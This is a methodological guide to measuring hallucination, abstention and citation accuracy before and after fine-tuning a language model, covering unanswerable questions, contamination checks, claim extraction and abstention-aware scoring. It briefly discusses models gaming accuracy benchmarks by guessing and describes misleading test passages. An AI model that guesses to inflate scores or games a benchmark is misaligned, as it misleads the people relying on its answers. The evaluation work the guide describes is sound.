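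Unanswerable questions are the hardest to write, because someone has to show that the thing they ask about doesn't exist. Naboulsi searched four indexes of papers and court cases for titles with similar spelling to each invented one, and rejected any invented title that partly matched a real one. Naboulsi then used a similarity model to compare the meaning of each remaining candidate with the top five search results, and rejected those that were too close. In a trial, the meaning check caught all 30 known near-duplicate pairs, but it also rejected 3 of 6 pairs of related but different papers. Such rejections are safer than missed matches because they only lose some usable questions. Naboulsi left out state courts because the case index covers their unreported decisions poorly, so an invented case might have matched a real one.

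Another approach is to ask about facts too recent for the model to know. *DeclineCraft* uses pages that people added to a Minecraft wiki after March 2025. The researchers dropped questions containing hints such as "new" or "recently", then checked for leaks by asking models the remaining questions without any documents. The best score was 19.8%, from a model with a published knowledge cut-off of June 2024, so it must have been guessing from older game rules. Since no other model did better, the researchers found no evidence that any had seen the new pages.

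The two approaches need different scoring rules. A model can correctly say that an invented court case doesn't exist. But when Qwen3-32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item in Minecraft, it was denying something it couldn't check, and the item had been added to the game. When models had no documents, such denials made up 32.4% of all responses to *DeclineCraft*'s unanswerable questions, so counting them as abstentions would change the results substantially.

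The test set needs answerable questions, whose documents contain the answer, as well as unanswerable ones, whose documents lack it. With only unanswerable questions, a model that always declined would score perfectly. Half the questions in the *RAGognizer* (2026) test set were unanswerable, so the ideal rejection rate was 50%, and a tuned Llama2-7B came close at 45%. A model could also get near 50% by declining the wrong questions, so each half needs its own score. In *RAGognizer*, hallucinations fell on both halves. Unanswerable questions are worth including even when the training data contains examples of abstention. *Sufficient Context* (2024) trained models on data that included some "I don't know" answers, and the models still hallucinated more often than they abstained.

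The prompt must also state whether the model may answer from memory. In a side experiment for *DeclineCraft*, models received one passage per question and an instruction to use nothing else. They declined 93–99% of unanswerable questions, but also 33–78% of answerable ones. Many of the refusals on answerable questions were correct under the instruction, because more than half of those questions were paired with a passage other than the one they came from. With a prompt that allowed the models to use their own knowledge, they declined only 5–19% of the answerable questions.

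### Checking for overlap with the training data

A question counts as "not trained on" only if the training data doesn't reveal its answer. The usual check is to look for runs of text that appear in both the training data and the test questions. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, developers searched the training data for any 8-gram (a run of eight words or tokens) that also appeared in a benchmark question, and removed matching documents. They acknowledge that this can't find paraphrased or translated questions. Some teams set a threshold for whole datasets. According to *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), the Tülu 3 team excluded a training set if it overlapped with more than 2% of the evaluation suite.

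Text matching misses most reworded duplicates. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for items that posed the same problem as a test item in different words or code. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs they found. To find these pairs, they ranked training items by how similar their embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) were to each test item's, then had a language model judge the closest matches. The judge missed 16.5% to 30.4% of one looser kind of match. They studied programming problems, which people can write in many ways, so the figures may be quite different for simple factual questions.

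A fine-tuning set is usually small enough to check thoroughly for overlap with the test set. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items by exact stretches of text, near-duplicate search and meaning. For factual questions, it also makes sense to search the training set for the subject and the answer together, because a training example can state a fact without asking about it. A test question that overlaps can go in the group of taught facts.

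At least some test questions should come from a source that had no part in the training data. Splitting one benchmark into a training half and a test half isn't enough. Spiesberger and colleagues tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Across their experiments, the gains mostly didn't carry over to related benchmarks. Overlap with the pre-training data matters less because the original and fine-tuned models share it, although fine-tuning may still change how readily a model recalls what it memorised.

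### What the model reads

To test grounded answering, run the same questions under four conditions:

- **Closed-book:** no passages.
- **Correct passages:** text that contains the evidence for the answer.
- **Retrieved passages:** whatever the search step returns.
- **Mixed passages:** correct ones with irrelevant ones added.

If a model does well with correct passages but badly with retrieved ones, the search step is probably at fault. If adding irrelevant passages lowers its score, the model is easily distracted, and running the same test on the original and fine-tuned models shows whether tuning reduced or worsened the problem.

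Pandey drew the correct and the retrieved passages from one corpus, a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia, so that a difference in the corpus couldn't explain the results. With passages of either kind added, Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters were scored wrong on between 42% and 64% of the questions they had answered correctly without any. The true loss is probably smaller, because the set of known questions came from a single run and the exact-match scoring rejected some correct but wordy answers. Pandey also counted a passage as correct if it contained the answer string, but a passage can contain the right name or year without supporting the answer.

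*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) controlled the passages more tightly. Every prompt with documents had five passages, so the number of passages couldn't explain a difference between conditions. In the mixed condition, three passages were correct, with repeats where a question had too few. The other two were passages that the retriever had ranked highly but that didn't contain the answer. Random passages would probably have been too easy to ignore. In a check of 200 mixed prompts, the evidence was sufficient or borderline in 96%.

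Setiawan also edited correct passages so that they supported a wrong answer, and prompted three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information. The models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when one passage was misleading. Setiawan counts all of those answers as failures, though the ones that repeated the planted error could pass a support check. This condition is worth adding for tools that will use unreliable sources, as long as it is scored separately. Setiawan could make a clean edit for only 532 of the 1,000 questions, so any comparison with the other conditions should use those 532.

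### What to freeze

The questions should be final before any model receives them. Naboulsi froze the set of 900 questions and published the file's hash, a short code that is computed from the contents and changes if they do. When 45 court opinions proved too recent, Naboulsi replaced them under a procedure registered in advance and kept the original file so that anyone could compare the two versions.

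The corpus and the retriever also need to stay the same in both tests. Across 12 models in *DeclineCraft*, correct abstention averaged 59.4% when keyword search chose the passages and 52.2% when embedding search did. In a set of 11 models, increasing the number of passages from five to ten lowered correct abstention from 56.8% to 51.7%. If a routine upgrade to the search step between the two tests caused a similar drop, it could be mistaken for damage from training.

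Both models also need the same chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), the same numerical precision and the same decoding settings. If the base model has no chat template, a plain prompt is worth trying as well. The test also needs a rule for scoring answers that reach the output limit. In *DeclineCraft*, 1.9% of answers reached the 16,000-token limit without finishing. *DeclineCraft* scored them as zero for accuracy but left them out of the abstention rates. A tuned model that rambles will reach the limit more often, so the results should include the number of answers that did so for each model.

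### A worked case: passage length

*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) measured how much one of these settings alone can affect the results. It used a 4-billion-parameter model on a laptop, with no further training. Each of the 63 tasks gave the model the title and abstract of a research paper published in 2025 as the question, and the model had to write a report with citations. The papers in the original paper's reference list, 17.7 on average, counted as the correct sources. The corpus held the 63 papers and everything they cited, 1,062 documents in all, so a missing citation had to result from the search or the model's choices.

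| Setting | Value in all eight runs |
|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 8-bit |
| Corpus | 1,062 documents, frozen and hashed |
| Retriever | Keyword and embedding search combined |
| Decoding | Temperature 0.2, one fixed seed |
| Context window | 8,192 tokens |
| Output limit | 2,000 tokens |

Chaganti varied only two things: whether the model received the correct papers or retrieved ones, and how many characters of each it saw, counting from the beginning. These are the shares of cited claims that the cited source supported:

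| Characters per source | Correct papers | Retrieved papers |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 800 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 1,200 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 1,500 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

On retrieved papers, the supported share rose by 13.5 points with no change to the model's weights. An evaluator who tested the starting model with 400-character passages and the tuned model with 1,500-character passages could attribute that gain to fine-tuning. This mistake is easy to make, since a team that trains on longer passages has a good reason to use them afterwards. Testing the starting model with the longer passages and the tuned model with the shorter ones could hide a real improvement.

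With 400 characters of text, support was 8 points lower for the correct papers than for the retrieved ones, but with 1,500 characters the two were level. Chaganti attributes this to the model citing more of the correct papers while being given too little of their text to support its claims. Showing more text hardly changed which papers the model cited. The search step found 43% of the correct papers at every length, and the model cited over 90% of those.

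The gain from longer passages is fairly secure for this set-up. Scores from a second automatic judge also rose on retrieved papers, from 0.44 to 0.61. However, the two judges agreed on only 75% of individual claims, Chaganti checked neither against human readers, and the experiment used only one seed. The cause of the gain is less clear, because the first 400 characters cover little more than the title and the start of the abstract, while the first 1,500 can extend further. The model may have benefited from seeing a different part of the paper as well as from seeing more of it. Testing a passage from the middle of the paper would help separate these two effects.

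The prompt and answer may also not fit in the context window together. At roughly four characters per token, 17.7 sources of 1,500 characters come to about 6,600 tokens, and adding a 2,000-token answer would overrun an 8,192-token window. Anyone who copies the design should log how much of each prompt reaches the model.

Longer passages don't always help. Chaganti cites earlier work in which replacing short snippets with full pages lowered citation scores. Fine-tuning may also change how much a model gains from extra text, so it is best to test both models at two or more passage lengths, including the one used in training.

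## Splitting answers into claims and pairing them with citations

An answer of several sentences can be right in some places and wrong in others, and each part may rest on a different source. After both models have answered the test questions, software therefore splits each answer into claims and matches the citations to them. An evaluator can easily mistake errors in this step for errors by the model that wrote the answer.

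Take an invented answer about a fictional town called Ellwick, from a model that had four numbered passages in its prompt:

| | Sentence | Passages cited |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clara Voss designed the Ellwick bridge, which opened in 1931. | 1 and 2 |
| 2 | The flood of 1953 closed it for two years. | 3 |
| 3 | She also designed the town library. | 2 and 4 |
| 4 | The bridge is the town's finest sight and carries 9,000 vehicles a day. | none |

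Passage 1 gives the year the bridge opened but doesn't name its designer. Passage 2 names Voss as the bridge's designer but gives no dates. Passage 3 describes the flood and the closure but doesn't give the length of the closure. Passage 4 names Voss as the library's designer. None of them mentions traffic.

### Whole answers, sentences or single facts

Suppose the bridge actually reopened after one year and everything else checkable in the answer is true. The answer is false if judged as a whole, but only one of its four sentences is false. An extractor that pulls out single facts and ignores the opinion in sentence 4 might find five claims, one of them false. If it also splits sentence 2 into the flood, the closure and the length of the closure, the error rate falls to one in seven. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the report also gives the unit.

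According to *Trust Before Fusion* (2026), scoring whole answers rewards a general match on topic and can mask a wrong year, place or name. The same thing can happen within a sentence. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how a judge can pass a three-part claim because evidence for two parts outweighs evidence against the third.

Splitting answers into very small claims also causes problems. FActScore, a 2023 method for checking biographies, uses "atomic facts", which *OpenFActScore* (2025) defines as short statements containing a single piece of information. Each one counts equally towards the score, but it is hard to decide when to stop splitting. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) give the example of a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York, which yields one claim per state but could also yield "California exists".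 Claims like that are nearly always true, so an extractor that produces many of them will make any model look more accurate. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT usually produced more.

Splitting doesn't reliably help the judge either. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change in accuracy for GPT-4 and mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) suggests that splitting helps only when each part of a claim comes with its own evidence. In that case, it raised F1, a combined measure of accuracy, by about 6 points on one dataset. When the parts all shared the evidence for the whole claim, that gain disappeared, and F1 fell by nearly 7 points on another dataset.

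Citations usually come at the end of a sentence, so the claims in that sentence share the same evidence. It therefore makes sense to check citations one sentence at a time and to check the truth of each claim separately.

### From sentences to claims

Extraction usually takes four steps, though some methods combine them in one prompt:

1. Split the answer into sentences, keeping the user's question alongside for context.
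2. Drop whatever nobody could check. In sentence 4, "the town's finest sight" goes and the traffic figure stays.
3. Fill in what each sentence takes from its surroundings. "She" in sentence 3 becomes "Clara Voss", and "the town library" becomes "the Ellwick town library".
4. Divide sentences that make several claims. Sentence 1 becomes one claim about the designer and another about the opening year.

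Missing context is harder to spot than an unresolved pronoun. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a checker might find that Smith opposes healthcare regulation and mark the claim false, even though the original sentence was true.

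FActScore has a language model break each sentence into independent facts, guided by worked examples. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) criticises it for leaving pronouns in place and for extracting everything, including opinions and hypothetical examples. Extracting everything matters less for biographies, which consist mostly of checkable facts, than for general answers.

Their own method, VeriScore, gives the language model one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after. It has the model extract only claims that describe a single event or state, keeping any details of time and place, so sentence 2 would probably stay in one piece. Three annotators compared VeriScore's claims with those of SAFE, which reuses FActScore's prompt almost unchanged, and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. However, they judged mainly how well each list avoided uncheckable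 material, which favours cautious extraction.

Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed, gives each step its own prompt. It first rewrites a sentence to keep only the checkable part. It then looks for ambiguity, and discards the sentence if readers who had seen the context would be unlikely to agree on its meaning. Only then does it divide what remains into claims. The researchers ran several extractors on the same 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, with GPT-4o doing the extraction each time:

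| Extractor | Claims | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details kept out | Claims that follow from the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 22,786 | 87.4% | 26.2% | 96.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 56.1% | 96.9% | 99.2% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 87.6% | 88.8% | 99.0% |

VeriScore excludes nearly all opinion but misses almost half of the checkable details, so any false ones among them go uncounted. Claimify has the best balance, although its developers ran the test themselves and GPT-4o also did the scoring. When the developers reviewed 80 sentences by hand, they agreed with 97% of the coverage labels. Claimify discards ambiguous sentences, which is a risk in a before-and-after test because a model that became vaguer would have more of its sentences left out.

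### When only the extractor changes

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured how much the choice of extractor can change a score. They ran different extractors on the same biographies of 500 people, written by each of 12 language models, and used the same checker throughout. Across extractors, the average share of claims that the checker found support for ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, and the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44.

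Most of that range in scores came from one extractor, which used a grammar parser and produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". The others all prompted a language model to split the text, and their averages fell between 33.0% and 35.3%. Switching between well-built extractors is therefore unlikely to change the average by 10 points. But the differences between models in such tests are often small too. GPT-4 scored 2.6 to 4.0 points above ChatGPT with every extractor except the parser-based one, where ChatGPT scored 1.2 points higher.

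Wanner and colleagues recommend checking each claim against the sentence it came from and removing any that the sentence doesn't contain. With FActScore's extractor, this filtering raised the average score from 35.3% to 38.0%. The extractor had fabricated most of the removed claims, which would otherwise have counted against the models.

Even the same extractor can give different results on the same text. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. It is therefore best to save the extracted claims and reuse them whenever the judge changes, and to repeat the extraction on a sample to measure how much the score varies by chance.

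### Attaching the citations

Onweller and colleagues, whose study of web research reports came up earlier, pair citations with text by fixed rules, without using a language model. This suits a comparison of two models, because the same text always gives the same result. Their parser works on Markdown, the plain-text notation that many models use for headings, links and lists:

1. **Clean the text.** The parser standardises spaces and line endings and removes blocks of computer code, which can contain symbols that look like citations.
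2. **Build a syntax tree.** The tree represents the layout of the document, such as its paragraphs and links, and not the grammar of its sentences.
3. **List the citations.** The parser finds numbered references, footnotes, links and bare web addresses. It expands a range such as 1–3 into three citations and merges repeated addresses.
4. **Assign them to sentences.** A citation at the end of a passage also covers the uncited sentences before it in that passage.

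The last rule is based on the common practice of putting one reference at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it. It doesn't affect the Ellwick answer, because no citation follows sentence 4. If sentence 4 came between sentences 2 and 3, however, the rule would assign it passages 2 and 4, neither of which mentions traffic. The evaluation would then record two bad citations for a sentence the model hadn't cited.

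The rule can assign citations wrongly in other ways. If a paragraph opens with a general remark from the model's own knowledge and ends with a cited figure, the rule attributes the remark to the figure's source. If a model cites a source first and describes it over the next three sentences, the citation should cover those sentences, but the rule leaves them uncited. Onweller and colleagues don't report how often the rule assigns citations correctly. It is safest to compute the results both with and without the rule, and to check a sample from each model by hand.

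A citation within a sentence may support only part of it. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that cups can be made of glass or plastic. If all the citations come at the end, a reader can't tell whether they cover both materials or only the second. If one follows "glass" and the others follow "plastic", the sentence can be divided between them. To do this, *ALiiCE* parses the sentence into a grammar tree, attaches each citation to the nearest word, and removes the parts that belong to other citations. This may matter more for small models. On a measure of how spread out the citations in a sentence are, where 0 means they all sit together, LLaMA-3-8B scored between 0.44 and 0.61, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 0.10 to 0.15.

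### How much text a citation points to

The size of the cited passage also affects the results. A system can number every sentence of a document, so that readers know exactly where to look, or number whole paragraphs. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters on 585 questions about long documents. The models always saw the full document, but the researchers divided it into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. They compared statements that cited similar amounts of text in total.

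The attribution quality score combined how many cited chunks were relevant with how fully they supported the statement. It was usually highest with chunks of four to eight sentences. Moving from the finest chunks to the best size raised attribution quality by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%, while answer correctness hardly changed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, the gain was between 2% and 67%, depending on how much text the statement cited. For statements citing 16 sentences or more, the baseline was chunks of two or four sentences, although Wang and colleagues describe the finest setting as sentence-level. Both ends of the 2–97% range come from comparisons with two-sentence chunks.

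Part of the gain probably comes from the scoring, which favors longer chunks because it counts a chunk as relevant if anything in it is relevant. Wang and colleagues reply that their measure of full support, which pools all the cited text, also tended to peak below the largest chunk size. That makes lenient scoring unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it doesn't show how much of the gain is real. They didn't measure how long people take to check a paragraph compared with a sentence.

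More importantly for a before-and-after test, chunk size can reverse a ranking. Among statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.536 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.398 with two-sentence chunks, but the larger model scored higher with four-sentence chunks. The starting and tuned models therefore need sources split into chunks the same way and, as with passage length, both are worth testing at more than one size.

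### When fine-tuning changes the writing

Even with everything held fixed, the extractor may handle the two models differently, because fine-tuning changes how a model writes. Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five methods meant to make it more factual. With four of them, biographies averaged between 23.5 and 29.8 claims, close to the starting model's 27.6. The fifth, FAITH, includes supervised fine-tuning on short answers to quiz-like questions, and that stage alone cut the average biography from 274 words to 3.

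Many of FAITH's answers contained no claims, so its score depended on how the evaluators treated those answers. On a set of general factual instructions, the share of supported claims was 0.101 if they scored answers without claims as zero and 0.781 if they excluded them. The starting model scored 0.618. The same answers and verdicts could therefore make FAITH look far worse or clearly better than the starting model.

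Smaller changes in style also matter. When the same team retrained the 2-billion-parameter model gemma-2b with another of the methods, its answers shrank from 705 words to 593, but the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) warns that a fixed splitting prompt may work less well when the density of facts varies. The share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times also fell from 33% to 19%, so an extractor that counted every repetition would have inflated the total more before retraining than after. *TriQua* (2026) found that counting repeated facts only once brought the total closer to human annotation.

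Formatting can also cause extraction errors. A list item such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" may be a recommendation or a report of what a company did, depending on the line that introduces the list. Metropolitansky and Larson note that this line can fall outside the extractor's window when the list is long. The problem will be more common if the model switches from paragraphs to lists after tuning. In another of Amatya and colleagues' experiments, a bug removed the opening tag around the model's reasoning before the text reached the fact extractor. The extractor then found 5.3 facts per response, down from 11.8, and found none in two fifths of responses.

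The extractor's prompt, its underlying model and its context window should all stay the same for both models, and it should process their answers in mixed order without labels. Refusals should be set aside first, since an extractor may turn "I have no information on this person" into a claim. The results for each model should then include:

- the number of answers that yielded no claims, and how the score treats them;
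- the number of sentences dropped as uncheckable, and the number dropped as ambiguous;
- the average number of claims per answer, after removing duplicates;
- the number of extractor outputs that the software couldn't read;
- the number of citation marks that the parser couldn't match to a source.

If any of these differs sharply between the two models, someone should read a sample of the affected answers before comparing scores. A rise in dropped sentences could mean the tuned model has become vaguer, or only that it has started using bullet points.

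## Scoring claims made without sources

Closed-book answers have no citations to check, so the evaluator has to check whether their claims are true. This involves comparing a short factual answer with a reference answer, or finding evidence for each claim in a long one. In both cases, the score depends heavily on how the evaluator counts questions the model declines to answer.

### Right, wrong or abstained

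Suppose the starting model answers 60 of 100 short questions and gets 15 wrong, while the tuned model answers 90 and gets 18 wrong:

| | Starting model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 72 |
| Wrong | 15 | 18 |
| Abstained | 40 | 10 |
| Accuracy (right, out of all questions) | 45% | 72% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 15% | 18% |
| Wrong, out of questions answered | 25% | 20% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 27% | 64% |

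The error rate among answers has fallen, but someone who asks all 100 questions now gets three more false answers.

Published tests use the name "hallucination rate" for both of the last two rows. *KGHaluBench* (2026) leaves abstentions out of the denominator when it counts answers that get the subject itself wrong, which corresponds to the 25% and 20%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by all the questions the model failed to get right, which gives 27% and 64%. Tuning therefore lowers the hallucination rate by the first definition and more than doubles it by the second. The rise to 64% makes the change look worse than it is, because the tuned model failed to get only 28 questions right, and those are probably the hardest. Printing the three counts for each model lets readers calculate whichever rate they want.

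The more questions a model answers wrongly before fine-tuning, the more errors it can avoid by abstaining. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-4B got 83.6% of the questions in PopQA (a set of questions about people, places and works) wrong and declined to answer only 1.6%. Fine-tuning could remove most of those errors by teaching the model to decline, without teaching it any new facts.

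### Putting a price on wrong answers

Plain accuracy gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason hallucinations survive post-training, since developers tune models to do well on tests that reward guessing. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth might give some. Their explanation is an argument about incentives, and they don't test whether different scoring would produce more truthful models, but plain accuracy rewards guessing whether or not the explanation is right.

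Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% means a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

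With one point per right answer and a penalty of λ points per wrong one, the starting model in the example scores 45 − 15λ and the tuned model scores 72 − 18λ. The tuned model gives 27 more right answers and 3 more wrong ones, so it scores higher as long as λ is below 9. But its score is negative once λ passes 4, and a model that declined every question would then beat both by scoring zero. It is therefore worth comparing both models with that baseline as well as with each other.

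A general benchmark can't set the right penalty, because the harm from a wrong answer differs between uses. Someone tuning a model for one purpose can at least estimate that harm. If people can't agree on a penalty, the evaluator can report the value at which the preferred model changes, such as the nine above.

Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the threshold and the penalty in the prompt, which lets the model adjust how often it answers. The calculation above applies the penalty to answers the models had already given, and both models might decline more questions if the prompt stated a penalty of 9. Running the same questions with several stated thresholds shows whether they do. As the threshold rises, a model that responds well should answer fewer questions and get a larger share of them right. Models don't always follow even a simple instruction of this kind. When Kalai and colleagues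 asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### How current tests treat abstention

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made *SimpleQA Verified* by cutting OpenAI's SimpleQA from 4,326 short questions to 1,000. They removed near-duplicates and ambiguous questions and corrected wrong reference answers. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. With c correct answers and A attempts on N questions, F1 is 2c/(N + A).

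*Thomson* (2026), a report on training a family of models, still uses this score and describes abstention under it as "neither free nor fatal". But the effect of a guess depends on the model's current score, because one more attempt raises F1 whenever its chance of being right is above half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 60% needs a chance above 30%, while a model with an F1 of 10% needs only a chance above 5%. Small models usually score low on obscure facts, so even guesses that are unlikely to be right can raise their F1.

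Results for larger models show that F1 can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. Claude Opus 4 scored 28.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 28.2, but out of every 100 questions, Claude got about 19 right and 16 wrong, while Gemini got 28 right and 69 wrong.

The grader also needs a rule for hedged answers, since fine-tuning often changes how a model hedges. Haas and colleagues grade a hedged reply by the answer it finally commits to. "Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure" counts as a correct answer about Barack Obama's children, and a hesitant wrong name counts as incorrect. A reply that lists possible names without choosing one counts as not attempted. For numbers, each reference answer has an accepted range, and a vague reply such as "more than 50k" counts as not attempted if it neither confirms nor contradicts that range. A model that says "around"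 more often after fine-tuning could therefore seem to abstain more.

AA-Omniscience penalizes errors directly. Its original version has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software, and its prompt instructs models to answer only if they are confident. The grader has a fourth outcome, partially correct, for an answer that is right but not precise enough. The index is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of questions and multiplied by 100, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. In the worked example, the index rises from 30 to 54. A model that declines every question scores 0, which Jackson and colleagues point out would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested.

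Small models tend to score well below that. *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (Artificial Analysis, April 2026) reports −42 for Qwen3.5 27B and −45 for Gemma 4 31B, against −10 for GPT-5 at medium effort. It links the gap to size, since larger models recall more facts. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* reports −83 for Liquid AI's LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking.

Small models can still improve a great deal by abstaining. Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B* compares two successive 8-billion-parameter models from Liquid AI. Accuracy rose only from 7.3% to 8.7%, but the index rose from −78 to −25. The published rates imply that wrong answers fell from about 86 to 33 per 100 questions, though about four in five of the newer model's definite answers were still wrong. The newer model seems to have become better at telling which questions to leave unanswered, because declining at random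 would also have removed more than half of its right answers. It had more pre-training, more reinforcement learning and a reasoning step, so the comparison can't show which of these helped.

In the current results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, another Liquid AI model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest hallucination rate of any model, at 8%. That is impressive for its size, but a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so the starting and tuned models need to be tested on the same version.

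### Scoring long answers

FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore score long answers in four steps: extract the claims, look for evidence on each one, have a language model decide whether the evidence supports the claim, and average the verdicts. They differ in where they look for evidence and in what they average.

FActScore, from Min and colleagues, has a model write biographies of people who have Wikipedia pages and checks each claim against passages from Wikipedia. An answer's score is the share of its claims that the passages support, and a model's score is the average over its answers. A true claim that Wikipedia doesn't mention lowers the score. The basic score doesn't measure how much an answer covers, so two correct sentences can outscore a full biography with one mistake. The original method leaves refusals out of the average, but later users have treated them differently.

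SAFE, from Wei and colleagues in 2024, uses Google Search in place of Wikipedia. A language model rewrites each claim so that it stands alone, drops claims that have nothing to do with the question, and may search several times before reaching a verdict. Wei and colleagues pair SAFE with a score that also rewards quantity. If an answer has S supported and U unsupported claims, then

precision = S/(S + U), recall = min(S/K, 1),

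where K is the number of supported claims that a reader might want. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two. VeriScore also searches Google and uses the same formula, with K set to the median number of claims per answer.

The choice of K can change which model scores higher. Suppose one answer has 9 supported claims out of 10, and another has 30 out of 40. With K at 10, the short answer scores 0.90 and the long one 0.86. With K at 30, the short answer drops to 0.45 and the long one stays at 0.86. If K is the median length of the answers under test, a tuned model that writes less can lower the K used to score it. It is safer to set K from the starting model's answers and keep it fixed.

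Recall in this sense counts supported claims without weighing their importance, so thirty trivial facts score as well as thirty important ones, and an answer can score well while leaving out the one thing the user needed. Errors on the web can also make SAFE and VeriScore's scores wrong, since a planted page such as the hot-dog ranking could count as evidence. VeriScore counts even a true claim as unsupported when a search finds nothing useful.

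All three give every claim the same weight, so a badly wrong answer can score too well. One model tested in *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) described the Pokémon Glaceon as a Water/Ice type that evolves from Wailord. It is an Ice type that evolves from Eevee. The description was largely made up, yet the checker marked 15 of its claims true, 4 false and 4 unknown, because most were vague enough to fit almost any Pokémon.

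Evaluators also have to decide how to score those unknown claims. Becker and colleagues exclude them, so the Glaceon answer counts as 79% supported. Counting them as unsupported would give 65%. Neither rule is clearly right, but a model that makes more obscure claims after tuning will look better if unknown claims are excluded.

### Fine-tuning on what the model already knows

Becker and colleagues' main experiment shows what these choices can do to a comparison of tuned models. Training on facts a model doesn't know can cause errors, so they tried to keep such facts out of the training answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 requests from Open Assistant, a public set of conversations that volunteers wrote. Besides standard fine-tuning on the original answers, they tested four ways of limiting the answers to what the model already knew:

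- **FLAME**, an earlier method, replaces the original answers to factual requests with answers that the base model wrote itself.
- **UNIT-cut**, also an earlier method, keeps the original answers but deletes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability.
- **Evidence Rewrite** starts from the base model's own answers, checks their claims against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported ones.
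- **Recall Rewrite** starts from the original answers and quizzes the base model on each factual claim, with five questions and two sampled answers to each. It keeps a claim if at least two of the questions produce a confirming answer and no more than two produce a contradicting one.

In the last two methods, a larger model then rewrites the answer around the surviving claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left. Recall Rewrite produced 302 refusals this way.

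Each tuned model then wrote biographies of 500 people. The number of false claims below follows from the other published figures:

| Training answers | Refused | Supported claims | False claims | Share supported | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
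| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

Recall Rewrite's FActScore of 76.4 is more than double the 33 for standard fine-tuning, but 50.4 of those points come from its 252 refusals, which Becker and colleagues count as fully supported. The 248 biographies it wrote average about 52. If refusals scored zero, its total would be 26, below the score for standard fine-tuning. Becker and colleagues say the higher score reflects a more cautious policy, not better writing at equal coverage.

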